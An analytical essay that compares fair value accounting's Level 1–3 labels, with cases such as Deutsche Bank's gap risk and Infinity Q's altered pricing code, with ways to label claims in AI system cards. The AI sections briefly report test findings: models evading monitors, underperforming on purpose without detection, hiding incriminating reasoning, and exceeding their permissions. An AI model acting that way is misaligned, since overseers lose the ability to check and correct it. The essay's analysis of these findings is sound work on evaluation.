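Deutsche Bank had the opposite position to AIG's. It bought protection, so it gained when credit markets got worse. In 2005 and 2006 it bought protection on about $98 billion of corporate credit from Canadian investment vehicles, which put up only $8.5 billion of collateral, or about 9%. If the protection became worth more than the collateral, the vehicles could refuse to add more and walk away. The bank would then collect only $100 million on a position worth $150 million but backed by $100 million of collateral. It called the risk of such a shortfall "gap risk".

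At first the bank could ask for more collateral once a position's value reached about half of the collateral behind it. After the market that funded the sellers froze in August 2007, a restructuring increased the collateral to $16.6 billion but made it harder for the bank to ask for more. The final agreement banned such requests altogether for 18 months. In 2008 the value of the positions rose from $2.63 billion to $10.65 billion, and the bank reported the gains. Gap risk would generally have risen too, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG* (2015) sets out how the bank's deduction for it shrank:

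| Period | How the bank measured gap risk | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | A 15% reduction in the positions' value | $200 million |
| First quarter of 2008 | The same amount, frozen | $200 million |
| Second quarter | A model built by the trading desk | $20 million |
| Third quarter | The model's figure for mid-September, frozen | $78 million |
| Fourth quarter | No measurement | $0 |

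If the deduction had only kept pace with the value of the positions, it would have been about $810 million at the end of the year.

The trading desk had not calibrated its model to market data. Even so, the model's estimate of gap risk had almost quadrupled by mid-September, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The bank turned the model off two weeks later. To protect itself, it bought options that would pay out if American share prices fell.

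In December, while negotiating with Canadian governments over the restructuring, the bank ran the model again to show how exposed it was. The model now put gap risk at about $1.5 billion, and a separate calculation with a standard option-pricing formula gave $3.3 billion. These figures weren't neutral either, because the bank benefited from a high number in the negotiations, as it had from a low one in its accounts. However, an outside expert working for the SEC's staff recreated a third model, which the bank's risk managers had developed but the bank had never adopted. That model also gave at least $1.5 billion.

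Deutsche Bank said it deducted nothing for the risk because it had no reliable way to measure it. The SEC accepted that the industry had no standard model but considered it unreasonable to stop counting the risk. The SEC's view seems right, because leaving a risk out has the same effect on the accounts as estimating it at zero, and none of the bank's methods supported an estimate of zero.

The bank's internal checks were weak too. Its risk managers had complained that nobody had done any analysis to justify the $200 million. The department responsible for valuation adjustments had no part in the decision to drop the deduction, and the team that was supposed to verify the traders' prices did not test gap risk. The bank paid a $55 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

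Level 3 would have been the right label for these positions, which relied on significant unobservable inputs. But a table of the inputs a company used doesn't show which ones it left out.

### Infinity Q's altered pricing service

James Velissaris, who founded the investment firm Infinity Q, told investors that an independent pricing service valued the firm's most complicated holdings. The service, run by Bloomberg, did produce the values, but Velissaris chose the models, entered the terms of each contract and could edit some of the valuation code. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) lists four methods of inflating the values: changing the code, entering false terms, choosing models that could not value the contract properly, and picking favourable estimates of volatility.

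Many of the holdings were swaps that paid Infinity Q more when a share index fluctuated more. Some counted these movements only while the index was within a certain range. One swap covered a European index while it was between about 2,653 and 4,168. Velissaris inserted "-2650" into the code next to the lower limit, which effectively reduced it to zero. This made the index more likely to count as within the range, so the service gave the swap a higher value. The main screen still showed a lower limit of 2,650.

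Infinity Q sometimes reported very different values for the same swap in its mutual fund and its hedge fund. Some values implied negative volatility, which is impossible. In the first quarter of 2020, when markets fell sharply, the mutual fund reported a gain of 8.95%, while the hedge fund index it used as a benchmark lost 8.98%. By September 2020, according to the SEC, Velissaris had overvalued the two funds by more than $1 billion. The inflated values brought in at least $26.9 million in fees.

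Infinity Q's auditor independently valued some of the swaps, but Velissaris gave it forged documents with altered terms, so its calculations confirmed the false values (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced*, 2023). A second model offers little protection if the person whose work it checks also supplies its inputs. The banks on the other side of the swaps offered a better comparison. They had very different values for the same contracts, and Infinity Q's policy was to compare its values with theirs every month.

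The firm that administered the funds had come close to finding the problem in April 2018. It told Infinity Q that any price the administrator did not download directly from the service counted as Infinity Q's own, because Infinity Q could still change the inputs. The accounting rule for prices bought from outside vendors works the same way. But nobody went on to discover that Infinity Q could also change the inputs behind the downloaded prices.

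Infinity Q also told investors that it had a valuation committee, but the committee had held no formal meetings since about 2018. Velissaris invented minutes for the SEC's investigators. The SEC later accused another committee member of failing to act on several warning signs. When the firm liquidated the funds in 2021, it sold the swaps for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their reported value. Velissaris received a 15-year prison sentence and agreed to forfeit about $22 million.

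### Five kinds of failure

The three levels directly record only one of the failures in these cases, the loss of observable inputs. To find the others, someone has to examine the choices behind the valuation.

1. Early recognition: Enron reported profits years before it could know whether it would earn them.
2. Lost observability: AIG's market data became scarce and erratic, and its own adjustments came to determine most of the result.
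3. Choice within a range: JPMorgan's traders used prices that were each within the quoted range, but they always chose the favourable side.
4. Omitted risk: Deutsche Bank found a risk hard to measure and stopped deducting anything for it.
5. Corrupted tools: Velissaris altered the inputs and code of a pricing service that investors believed was independent.

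## What research found about the three levels

A label that misses most such failures could still be useful if it made readers more careful or companies more honest. Accounting researchers have tested whether it does, mainly on American banks and insurers. Investors probably notice the label, but it is less clear that they discount the right companies. The best evidence that estimates become more accurate is about the numbers that companies publish alongside the label.

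### How investors price each level

Researchers usually start with share prices. They split a bank's assets into Levels 1, 2 and 3 and everything the bank does not carry at fair value, and divide each amount by the number of shares. Then they estimate an equation like this one across many banks:

share price = a + b₁ × Level 1 assets + b₂ × Level 2 assets + b₃ × Level 3 assets + other assets, liabilities and earnings, each with its own coefficient

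The valuation coefficient b₃ is the difference in share price associated with one more dollar of Level 3 assets per share, holding the rest of the equation constant. Suppose two banks are identical except that one reports an extra $10 of Level 3 assets per share. If investors believe the figure, that bank's shares should cost $10 more, and the coefficient is one. If they cost only $8.70 more, the coefficient is 0.87. A coefficient below one means the difference in share price is smaller than the difference in reported assets, whatever the reason.

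Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, estimated these coefficients for American banks in the first three quarters of 2008. They got about 0.97 for Levels 1 and 2 but only 0.68 for Level 3. Goh, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, extended the work to 2011, with 6,893 quarterly observations of banks and other financial companies:

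| Value of one reported dollar | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 assets | $0.96 | $1.07 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| Level 2 assets | $0.85 | $0.96 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.96 |
| Level 3 assets | $0.79 | $0.85 | $0.88 | $0.88 | $0.87 |
| Net assets not at fair value | $0.78 | $0.89 | $0.94 | $0.91 | $0.90 |

The gap between Levels 1 and 3 narrowed from 17 cents in 2008 to 12 cents in 2011, but the gap between Levels 2 and 3 went from 6 cents to 7. Goh and colleagues conclude that the differences between the levels shrank as markets recovered, partly because by 2011 Level 3 no longer differed from the other levels by a statistically significant amount. That seems too strong, because the 2011 estimate of the gap between Levels 2 and 3 was too imprecise to rule out chance.

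The pattern is also fragile. When Goh and colleagues, at a referee's suggestion, divided all the variables by total assets instead of by the number of shares, the steady decline from Level 1 to Level 3 disappeared. Level 3 assets made up only 0.03% of total assets in the median observation, so the result depends heavily on a minority of companies with large holdings.

A smaller result from Song and colleagues is better evidence that investors notice the label. Banks already reported fair values by type of asset, such as mortgage securities or derivatives. Splitting each type by level explained share prices somewhat better than the types alone did, so investors weren't only reacting to the kind of asset a bank owned.

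### Why the label may not cause the discount

The ideal test would attach different labels to identical assets at random. In real accounts, Level 3 assets differ in kind from Level 1 assets, and banks choose which assets to buy. Most companies adopted the labels in the first quarter of 2008, during a financial crisis, which left no large group of similar banks without labels for comparison. Researchers also can't check how investors treated the same assets earlier, because companies had not disclosed how much of their holdings would have been Level 3.

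The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. It covers assets with no level, mostly loans that banks carry at cost. In 2008 investors valued a dollar of these at 78 cents, almost the same as a dollar of Level 3 assets, so they seem to have distrusted many of the assets banks held that year, whether or not those assets had a level.

This is close to the main objection in the literature. Suppose investors fully believe banks' Level 3 values, but banks with more Level 3 assets tend to have worse loans. If the loans are worth $2 less than the accounts show for every extra $10 of Level 3 assets, the share price rises by only $8 for each extra $10. The equation uses the loans' reported value, not their true value, so it attributes the missing $2 to Level 3 and produces a coefficient of 0.8.

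Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan (2016), in *Who's the fairest of them all?*, avoided this problem by studying closed-end funds, investment funds with a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange. These funds carry nearly everything they own at fair value, so no large loan book distorts the result. They found that Level 3 values explained the funds' share prices about as well as Level 1 and Level 2 values did, and attributed the earlier findings to the missing data. Carroll, Linsmeier and Petroni, in *The Reliability of Fair Value versus Historical Cost Information*, had already made a similar argument from closed-end funds. They found that fair values remained informative even for shares that rarely trade, including those of private companies.

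The fund result suggests that investors don't automatically discount everything in Level 3. It doesn't prove that they trusted banks' Level 3 values in 2008, because a fund is much simpler than a bank and investors may have had better reasons to believe its values. But the bank studies can't show how much of the discount is due to Level 3, and it could be very little.

Studies of risk have a similar weakness. A share's beta measures how strongly it moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall by 12% when the market falls by 10%, and investors usually want a higher return for holding shares with higher betas. Riedl and Serafeim (2011), in *Information Risk and Fair Values*, estimated a separate beta for each level of assets at American financial institutions and found higher betas for Level 3. They attribute this to the poorer information about those assets. However, many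 Level 3 assets were complicated mortgage securities and derivatives, which might have had high betas even if everyone had known exactly what they were worth.

### Whether the discount is accurate

Suppose investors do pay 87 cents for each dollar of reported Level 3 assets. The discount could be accurate, or the assets could be worth the full dollar and investors could be penalizing honest companies. Share prices can't show which is true because they reflect only what investors believe.

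They do offer some hints about what worried investors. When Song and colleagues divided their banks by the quality of corporate governance, meaning how well the board and others supervise management, the results were very different:

| Value of one reported dollar | Weak governance | Strong governance |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 assets | $0.81 | $1.01 |
| Level 2 assets | $0.83 | $0.97 |
| Level 3 assets | $0.06 | $0.82 |

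This would make sense if investors cared about who could challenge management's estimates. But taken literally, the 6 cents means that investors considered the Level 3 assets of weakly governed banks almost worthless. These banks more likely had other problems that the equation did not capture, since even their Level 1 assets, whose prices anyone could look up, appear to be worth only 81 cents on the dollar.

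Investors might also apply a discount because they expect honest mistakes rather than inflated values. Goh and colleagues reasoned that a bank reporting large gains on its Level 3 assets should look more suspicious than one reporting losses. Investors did not price the two banks' assets differently, so Goh and colleagues think honest error is the more likely explanation.

Their figures for liabilities support the same conclusion. A company that wanted to look healthier would understate its liabilities, so suspicious investors should count a reported dollar of Level 3 liabilities as more than a dollar. Song and colleagues found this in data from 2008. Over the longer period, however, Goh and colleagues found that investors counted it as only 87 cents, the same as for assets. Random errors could produce both results, because the highest reported values tend to be those with upward errors, so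 share prices vary less than the reported values do. The evidence is weak, though, because companies with many Level 3 assets usually had many Level 3 liabilities too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

A Level 3 value can also be better than a Level 2 value. *Fair Value Accounting, Illiquid Assets, and Financial Stability*, a theoretical paper, assumes that a bank can use its private information in a Level 3 value, while a Level 2 value uses only public information. Some evidence that this matters comes from mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to fees for collecting other people's mortgage payments. The fees stop when a borrower repays early, and a bank may know its own borrowers better than the market does. In *Level 3 Fair Value Measurement and Systemic Risk*, Liao, Ott and colleagues (2022) review a study by Altamuro and Zhang (2013), which found that Level 3 values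 of these rights reflected future cash flows better than Level 2 values did. The advantage was concentrated in banks that disclosed assumptions such as the rate of early repayment.

### What insurers reported for the same security

Insurers offer a more direct test, because many own the same securities and American regulators require them to report a value for each one. Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018), in *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, compared each insurer's value with the consensus among the holders. If most insurers value a bond at 92 and one values it at 97, that insurer has inflated the value by 5. The method can't detect an error that every holder makes, but it compares values for the same asset, which the studies of bank shares could not do.

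Estimates were more inflated when an insurer classified a security as Level 3 while the consensus was Level 2. This is hard to explain by the insurer lacking data that the others had, because a lack of data should produce low estimates about as often as high ones.

Insurers also reported higher values when they made the estimate themselves, whatever the level, and those with stronger incentives to look financially healthy were more likely to do so. Among insurers with publicly traded shares, some that inflated values this way reported using Level 2 inputs, which may have made the inflation harder to detect. An investor who distrusted only Level 3 would have missed these insurers and marked down any competitor that honestly labelled its estimates Level 3.

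These results suggest that a reader needs to know who produced a number as well as how observable its inputs were. But Hanley and colleagues can't show how the labels affected insurers' behaviour, because each insurer chose both its estimate and its label, and the same incentive could have influenced both.

### Banks that avoided the label

Companies can also avoid assets that would need an unflattering label. Iselin and Nicoletti (2017), in *The effects of SFAS 157 disclosures on investment decisions*, looked at mortgage securities not backed by a government-sponsored agency, the type of asset most likely to belong in Level 3. They compared public and private banks before and after the standard. Relative to private banks, public banks changed their portfolios so that the disclosure rules covered a smaller percentage of these securities.

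Banks responded partly by changing what they owned and partly by changing how they classified it. For example, a bank that says it will hold a security until it matures can carry it at cost, and then doesn't have to give it a level in the same way. Selling an opaque security reduces a bank's exposure, while reclassifying it leaves the exposure unchanged and gives investors less information about it.

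Comparing public banks with private ones makes this study more convincing than a before-and-after test, because both groups went through the same crisis. But public banks may have had other reasons to reduce these holdings, such as pressure from shareholders who had just watched similar securities collapse.

*Risk Shifting and Fair Value Accounting in the Banking Industry*, a dissertation on the 100 largest publicly traded bank holding companies, found no overall effect of the standard on how much they invested in securities that could become hard to sell. Banks with a high need for ready funding reduced their riskier holdings while banks with a low need increased theirs, so an average across all the banks would not have shown either change. This doesn't contradict the findings of Iselin and Nicoletti, who studied a narrower type of security and also counted changes in classification.

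An AI developer that had to label its judgment calls would have a similar choice. It could run a test to replace the judgment with a measurement, or it could keep the conclusion and stop publishing the judgment behind it.

### Whether the extra disclosures helped

The Financial Accounting Foundation, which oversees FASB, reviewed the American standard and generally found in February 2014 that it had achieved its expected benefits, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The IASB finished reviewing IFRS 13 in 2018 and also decided that the standard was working as intended. But the board heard complaints that companies filled their disclosures with boilerplate and combined too many different assets in one figure.

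Researchers have tried to measure the benefits for analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors. Barron, Chung and Ow Yong (2016), in *The effect of Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 157*, used a measure of analysts' uncertainty that combines how much they disagree with how wrong they are on average:

uncertainty = (1 − 1/N) × variance of the forecasts + (average forecast − actual earnings)²

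N is the number of forecasts. If two analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 and $1.20 a share and the company earns $1.30, the variance is 0.02 and the squared error of the average is 0.04, so uncertainty is 0.05. If they read the company's report and revise their forecasts to $1.10 and $1.20, uncertainty falls to 0.025.

Barron and colleagues calculated this change for analysts who made a forecast in the month before a company filed its accounts and revised it in the month after. They compared companies whose Level 3 items exceeded 1% of total assets with similar companies that had none, using 3,085 quarterly observations from late 2005 to mid-2010. After the standard took effect, the accounts reduced uncertainty more than they had before, and the improvement was larger for companies with Level 3 items. Unrealized gains and losses on Level 3 items also helped predict the next year's earnings,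 which would be surprising if the values were mostly noise or manipulation.

The comparison controls for company size, debt and share price volatility, among other differences, but not for the fact that the crisis probably hit Level 3 assets hardest. Analysts may have learned more from the accounts of companies with those assets because the accounts suddenly contained more bad news. And since companies adopted the levels and the reconciliation together, the study can't show which one helped. Liao and colleagues also review research that found analysts' forecasts differ more when a bank has more Level 3 assets. Both findings could be true, because disclosure can make an opaque asset easier to understand but still leave it harder to understand than a listed share.

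Some companies voluntarily explain how they check their fair value estimates. *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates* (Chung et al., 2017) found that companies with more opaque assets were more likely to do this. In a matched sample, the coefficient on Level 3 assets was 0.19 higher for companies that gave these explanations, about twice the difference for Levels 1 and 2. Investors cared most about whether prices came from an independent source and whether someone had checked that the company used the right level.

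That result is encouraging for anyone who wants outside checks on labels, but the companies chose to make these statements, and better-run companies may have had more to say. Companies could also have earned the same reward with false statements. Infinity Q's investors, for instance, had heard that an independent service priced their fund. Chung and colleagues also checked a small sample by hand and found that a company's explanations varied little between its quarterly and annual reports.

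The strongest evidence that disclosure improves the estimates themselves comes from a 2011 update to the American rules, which added the requirements on Level 3 inputs, valuation processes and sensitivity. Liao and colleagues studied 263 bank holding companies from 2010 to 2013, before and after the update. They used Level 2 assets for comparison because the update did not affect disclosures about them.

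Before the update, banks with more Level 3 assets tended to report more losses on their investment securities later, which suggests they had been slow to admit that the values had fallen. This link was stronger for Level 3 than for Level 2, and it weakened significantly after the update. The link between Level 3 assets and a bank's contribution to risk across the banking system also weakened significantly. That result held within asset-backed securities and within derivatives, so a shift from one type of asset to the other does not explain it.

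The Level 3 label had existed for several years before the new rule, and it had not stopped banks from delaying losses. The rule let readers see the assumptions. Systemic risk fell mainly among banks that gave clear figures for their inputs, which fits the complaints about boilerplate. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their additional tests is perfect. Banks that publish clear figures may also have better internal controls, in which case their estimates might have improved without the new rule.

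## Sorting safety claims into measurement, extrapolation and judgment

AI developers could repeat the banks' experience if they labelled their conclusions but not the assumptions behind them. Before labelling either, they need a way to decide which tier a claim belongs to.

### A test for each tier

A claim is a measured result if rerunning a specified test on the same model version, with the same scoring rules, would settle whether the claim is true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has many of these. One is that the model resisted indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while it works) in 99.79% of queries, up from an earlier figure of 96.23%.

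Outsiders can't easily repeat this test because OpenAI ran it with its own automated attacker. The claim is still a measured result, because a rerun would settle it, even if only OpenAI can do one. Accountants would not normally call such a number "observable", because it comes from the company's own records.

A claim is an extrapolation if it goes beyond what was tested but a competent outsider, given the measured results and the developer's method, would get about the same answer. Suppose OpenAI wanted to estimate how often Astra would resist all 100 attacks from someone who attacks it 100 times. If each attack has the same independent chance of working, the answer is 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 81%. At the earlier figure, it is 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. Anyone can check this arithmetic and question the assumption behind it, because real attackers learn from their failures.

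A claim is a judgment call if two well-informed people could accept all the measurements and methods and still disagree without either having made a mistake, as they could about whether 81% is good enough.

The tests apply to the exact wording of a claim. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of just doing the task. The company wanted to make clearer that it measures only "verbalized" metagaming, which appears in the model's written reasoning. That word limits the claim to a measured result. Readers could otherwise take the same number as a claim about everything the model considers, which would be an extrapolation at best.

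### Hard cases

Developers often have a model or another automated system score their tests. The scores are measured results, but a claim about the behaviour behind them is not. For example, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that a flagging system catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent tasks. Then:

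real rate = (flag rate − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005)

If the system flags 2% of Sol's tasks and 1% of Astra's, the real rates of misbehavior are about 1.9% and 0.6%, so Astra has half as many flags but about a third as many real cases. Comparing the real rates would be an extrapolation if the system's error rates were published, but without them the claim that "Astra misbehaves half as often" is a judgment.

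The error rates could also differ between the two models. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to in tests. Flags might therefore have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to spot.

Expert opinion can look like measurement when developers count it. Mowshowitz quotes a biology exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card in which participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the second, 14 of 16 said so. The counts measure what participants said, but whether they could have finished in time without the model is still a judgment, however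 many of them agree. A comparison group working without the model could turn it into a measured result.

Graders also estimated that someone without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures summarise opinions about hypothetical work, so they belong in the judgment tier, even though the decimal point in 8.4 makes it look like a measurement.

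The third hard case is a result from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic says that the results in its Mythos 5.1 card come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise, though outside evaluators may test different iterations. A score from an earlier checkpoint is a measurement of that checkpoint. It supports an extrapolation to the released model if the developer reran some of the tests on both and reports how much the scores differed. Otherwise the developer is judging that the later training made no important difference. Accountants similarly reserve Level 1 for identical items.

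Developers sometimes test a different version on purpose. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but discounting the score was a judgment call, and readers should be able to find such judgments.

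### Eight claims from the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published this card on 3 September 2026 and released the model's successor, GPT-6.2, in November. The table classifies eight of the card's claims, hand-picked to show the range, so the number in each tier has no significance.

| Claim | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra resisted indirect prompt injections in 99.79% of queries | Measured result | OpenAI could rerun the attacks and count again |
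| Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol | Measured result | The claim is about flags, which OpenAI can count |
| In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection | Measured result | OpenAI observed this in specified tests |
| Gains against attackers held out of training are promising evidence that Astra's robustness generalizes | Extrapolation | The method is clear: test on attackers quite different from those in training, then infer resistance to other new ones |
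| Astra's high refusal rates reflect the effectiveness of its robustness training | Judgment call | OpenAI "believes" this. Comparing Astra with a copy that lacked the training would test it |
| The risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning | Judgment call | OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden reasoning, and people could disagree about how much that proves |
| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Judgment call | Someone has to weigh better behaviour in tests against reasoning that is harder to monitor |
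| Astra reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Judgment call | The threshold depends on phrases such as "many well-protected systems" |

The claim that Astra is better aligned shows why these labels would help. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, goes further and calls Astra the company's "most aligned model". OpenAI supported this with a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

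That measured result is impressive, but it covers one kind of misbehaviour in one test. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Someone who read only the announcement would have seen a measurement next to a much broader judgment, with nothing to show which was which.

OpenAI is more careful with another set of test conversations, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns readers that the error rates don't represent average use. That warning rules out the extrapolation readers are most likely to make. A labelling scheme should leave room for such warnings, because a measured result is much more useful when readers know what they can't infer from it.

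### The label on the conclusion

Fair value accounting classifies a measurement by its least observable significant input. If AI developers applied the same rule, they would classify nearly every conclusion about releasing a model as judgment, because nearly every such conclusion depends significantly on judgment.

The newest cards fit this pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's main findings, which begin with "we determined". The company determined that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical risks, but that only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic likewise wrote that it "judged" Mythos 5.1 to be below its higher weapons threshold, and that it was somewhat uncertain about this.

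Some of these conclusions need more judgment than others. A developer can show that a model has an ability by recording enough successes, but to show that it lacks one, the developer has to argue that nobody would get better results with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt. OpenAI's finding about Sol and self-improvement therefore probably relies more on judgment than its finding about Astra, yet both would get the same label.

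A developer can't move a claim out of the judgment tier by fixing a cutoff score in advance, because choosing the cutoff is itself a judgment. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls below the higher weapons threshold, but wants to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Suppose Anthropic had announced that any report scoring 7 out of 10 for feasibility would count. Anyone could then work out the conclusion from the scores, but someone would still have had to choose the 7. Choosing it early is valuable because the company can't adjust it after seeing the results.

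*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. A benchmark score is descriptive. It becomes part of a normative claim when authors use it to argue that a developer should release a model, that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. Release conclusions are normative by this definition. Better tests can't settle them because they depend partly on how much risk is acceptable, which no test can measure.

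Weak models are an exception. If a small model fails every basic chemistry question, all reasonable people would agree that it can't replace a weapons expert. Judgment makes no significant difference to that conclusion, so it could count as an extrapolation. Readers could then tell from the label when a model had become good enough for judgment to matter. But the leading developers' models passed that point some time ago, and all their cards since then would carry the same label.

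Accountants don't have this problem because the assets they classify are spread across the levels. In the international standard's example company, about 36% of the assets at fair value are in Level 3, so an investor learns something from an asset's label.

### Labelling each step

Developers should therefore label the steps of an argument. The biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 gives an idea of how this might look. Anthropic reported that no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. To get from there to the conclusion about the weapons threshold, a reader needs roughly these steps:

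1. No report has scored above 3 out of 10. (Measured result)
2. The graders' scores reflect how workable the plans really are. (Judgment call)
3. A real weapons team would not get much more out of the model than these teams did. (Judgment call)
4. A model that could replace rare experts would have led to better reports. (Judgment call)
5. Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. (Judgment call, by the lowest-input rule)

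Anthropic did not set out the argument in this form, and it had other evidence too. But separating the steps shows that the three judgments in the middle need different checks, which a single "judgment call" label on the conclusion would hide. Anthropic could check the second step by having someone carry out a harmless plan in a laboratory. It could check the third, at least partly, by giving more teams more time. It can't test the fourth until such a model exists.

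The way the steps combine also needs a label. In its August risk report, Anthropic rates unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". The wording is only "unlikely" in two of the four supporting subclaims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, so the main claim is stronger than any of them.

Combining several pieces of evidence to support one main claim can be sound. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and the alignment tests would miss 30% of such cases but never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. But if such a model would always recognise the tests and pass them, the chance stays at 20% after a clean result. The strength of the main claim therefore depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. Unless Anthropic states a method for combining them,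 combining them is another judgment.

Labeling every step would make long documents longer, though probably not by much. That risk report's argument on misalignment has eight main claims and eight subclaims, so a label with a 30-word reason for each would add fewer than 500 words. The Mythos 5.1 card is harder because most of it is continuous prose, but the evaluations under Anthropic's safety policy take up only about 31 of its more than 200 pages. If those pages contain 100 steps that matter, labeling them this way would add 3,000 words, or perhaps seven pages. The 40 pages on general capabilities would need no labels, since they mostly report benchmark scores that don't support a safety decision.

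The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used for threshold decisions from "additional informational assessments". If only the first group needed labels, the work would be manageable. But reviewers would have to check that companies weren't avoiding labels by moving awkward evidence into the second group, much as some banks reclassified securities to keep them out of the fair value disclosures.

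The time needed to write good reasons is likely to be a bigger burden than the extra pages. Companies that have to explain 100 steps may start reusing the same sentence, as companies did in their Level 3 fair value disclosures. Explaining 20 important steps properly would be better.

Some researchers doubt that evidence about AI fits into separate categories. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They sort claims, arguments and evidence separately, and list seven families of evidence, including empirical, expert-driven and model-based. They expect the categories to overlap and treat them as different ways of looking at the same argument.

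The same evidence can be both empirical and expert-driven, as the graders' scores in the biology exercise are. The three tiers of measurement, extrapolation and judgment avoid some of this overlap because they apply to sentences. "The graders gave it 3 out of 10" and "the plan would not work" draw on the same evidence but belong in different tiers. A developer would often have to split a sentence in two before labelling it, which is extra work but makes the claim clearer.

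### What other schemes grade

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose three tiers, but theirs depend on who can inspect the evidence. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to apply them to papers that make safety claims about the most capable models:

| Their tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
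| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, because even confidential review isn't feasible | Context only, not a release or threshold claim |

Access and observability are separate properties, so readers can't infer one from a grade for the other. A test of weapons knowledge that a company can't show to anyone is still a measured result, in the restricted tier. If a company published every document its staff had considered, their opinion about those documents would still be a judgment.

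In accounting, a Level 3 asset counts in full on the balance sheet, but a claim in the restricted tier can't support the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. This gives system card authors a strong reason to let someone see the evidence. The same rule would not work for judgment calls, because every conclusion that a model is below a threshold contains at least one, and no developer would be able to justify releasing a frontier model.

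Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require authors to list each safety claim in a claim inventory, along with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, the tier they request and the main uncertainties, including changes between checkpoints. Developers could easily add a column that labels each claim as a measured result, an extrapolation or a judgment call.

The proposal responds to what its authors call an "evidential inversion": the more consequential a claim about AI is, the harder it is to reproduce. They rate the reproducibility of standard image-recognition results as high and that of conclusions about systemic risk as near zero. Those ratings are partly their own judgment, but a count of claims points the same way. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment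 on a three-point scale:

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Neither source is a good stand-in for frontier developers' system cards, which are far longer and come from companies with large safety teams. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the choice of documents. The gap between safety claims and other claims is a more useful finding than the overall share, and the count would be worth repeating on frontier system cards.

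The label "extrapolation" doesn't show how far an estimate goes beyond its data. In a system card, extrapolations from one attack to 100 and from one attack to a million would get the same label, although the second is much riskier. Mining, an older field, has classes that show this difference. Mining companies have to estimate how much metal is in the ground from a limited number of drill holes. Under codes such as Australia's JORC Code, they classify a mineral resource as inferred, indicated or measured as geological confidence grows. Even a "measured" resource is partly an estimate of what lies between the holes, so all three classes would be extrapolations in the scheme for AI claims.

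The mining code also requires a named "competent person" with relevant experience to take responsibility for the estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI instead attribute their conclusions to a collective "we", as in "we judge" and "we determined".

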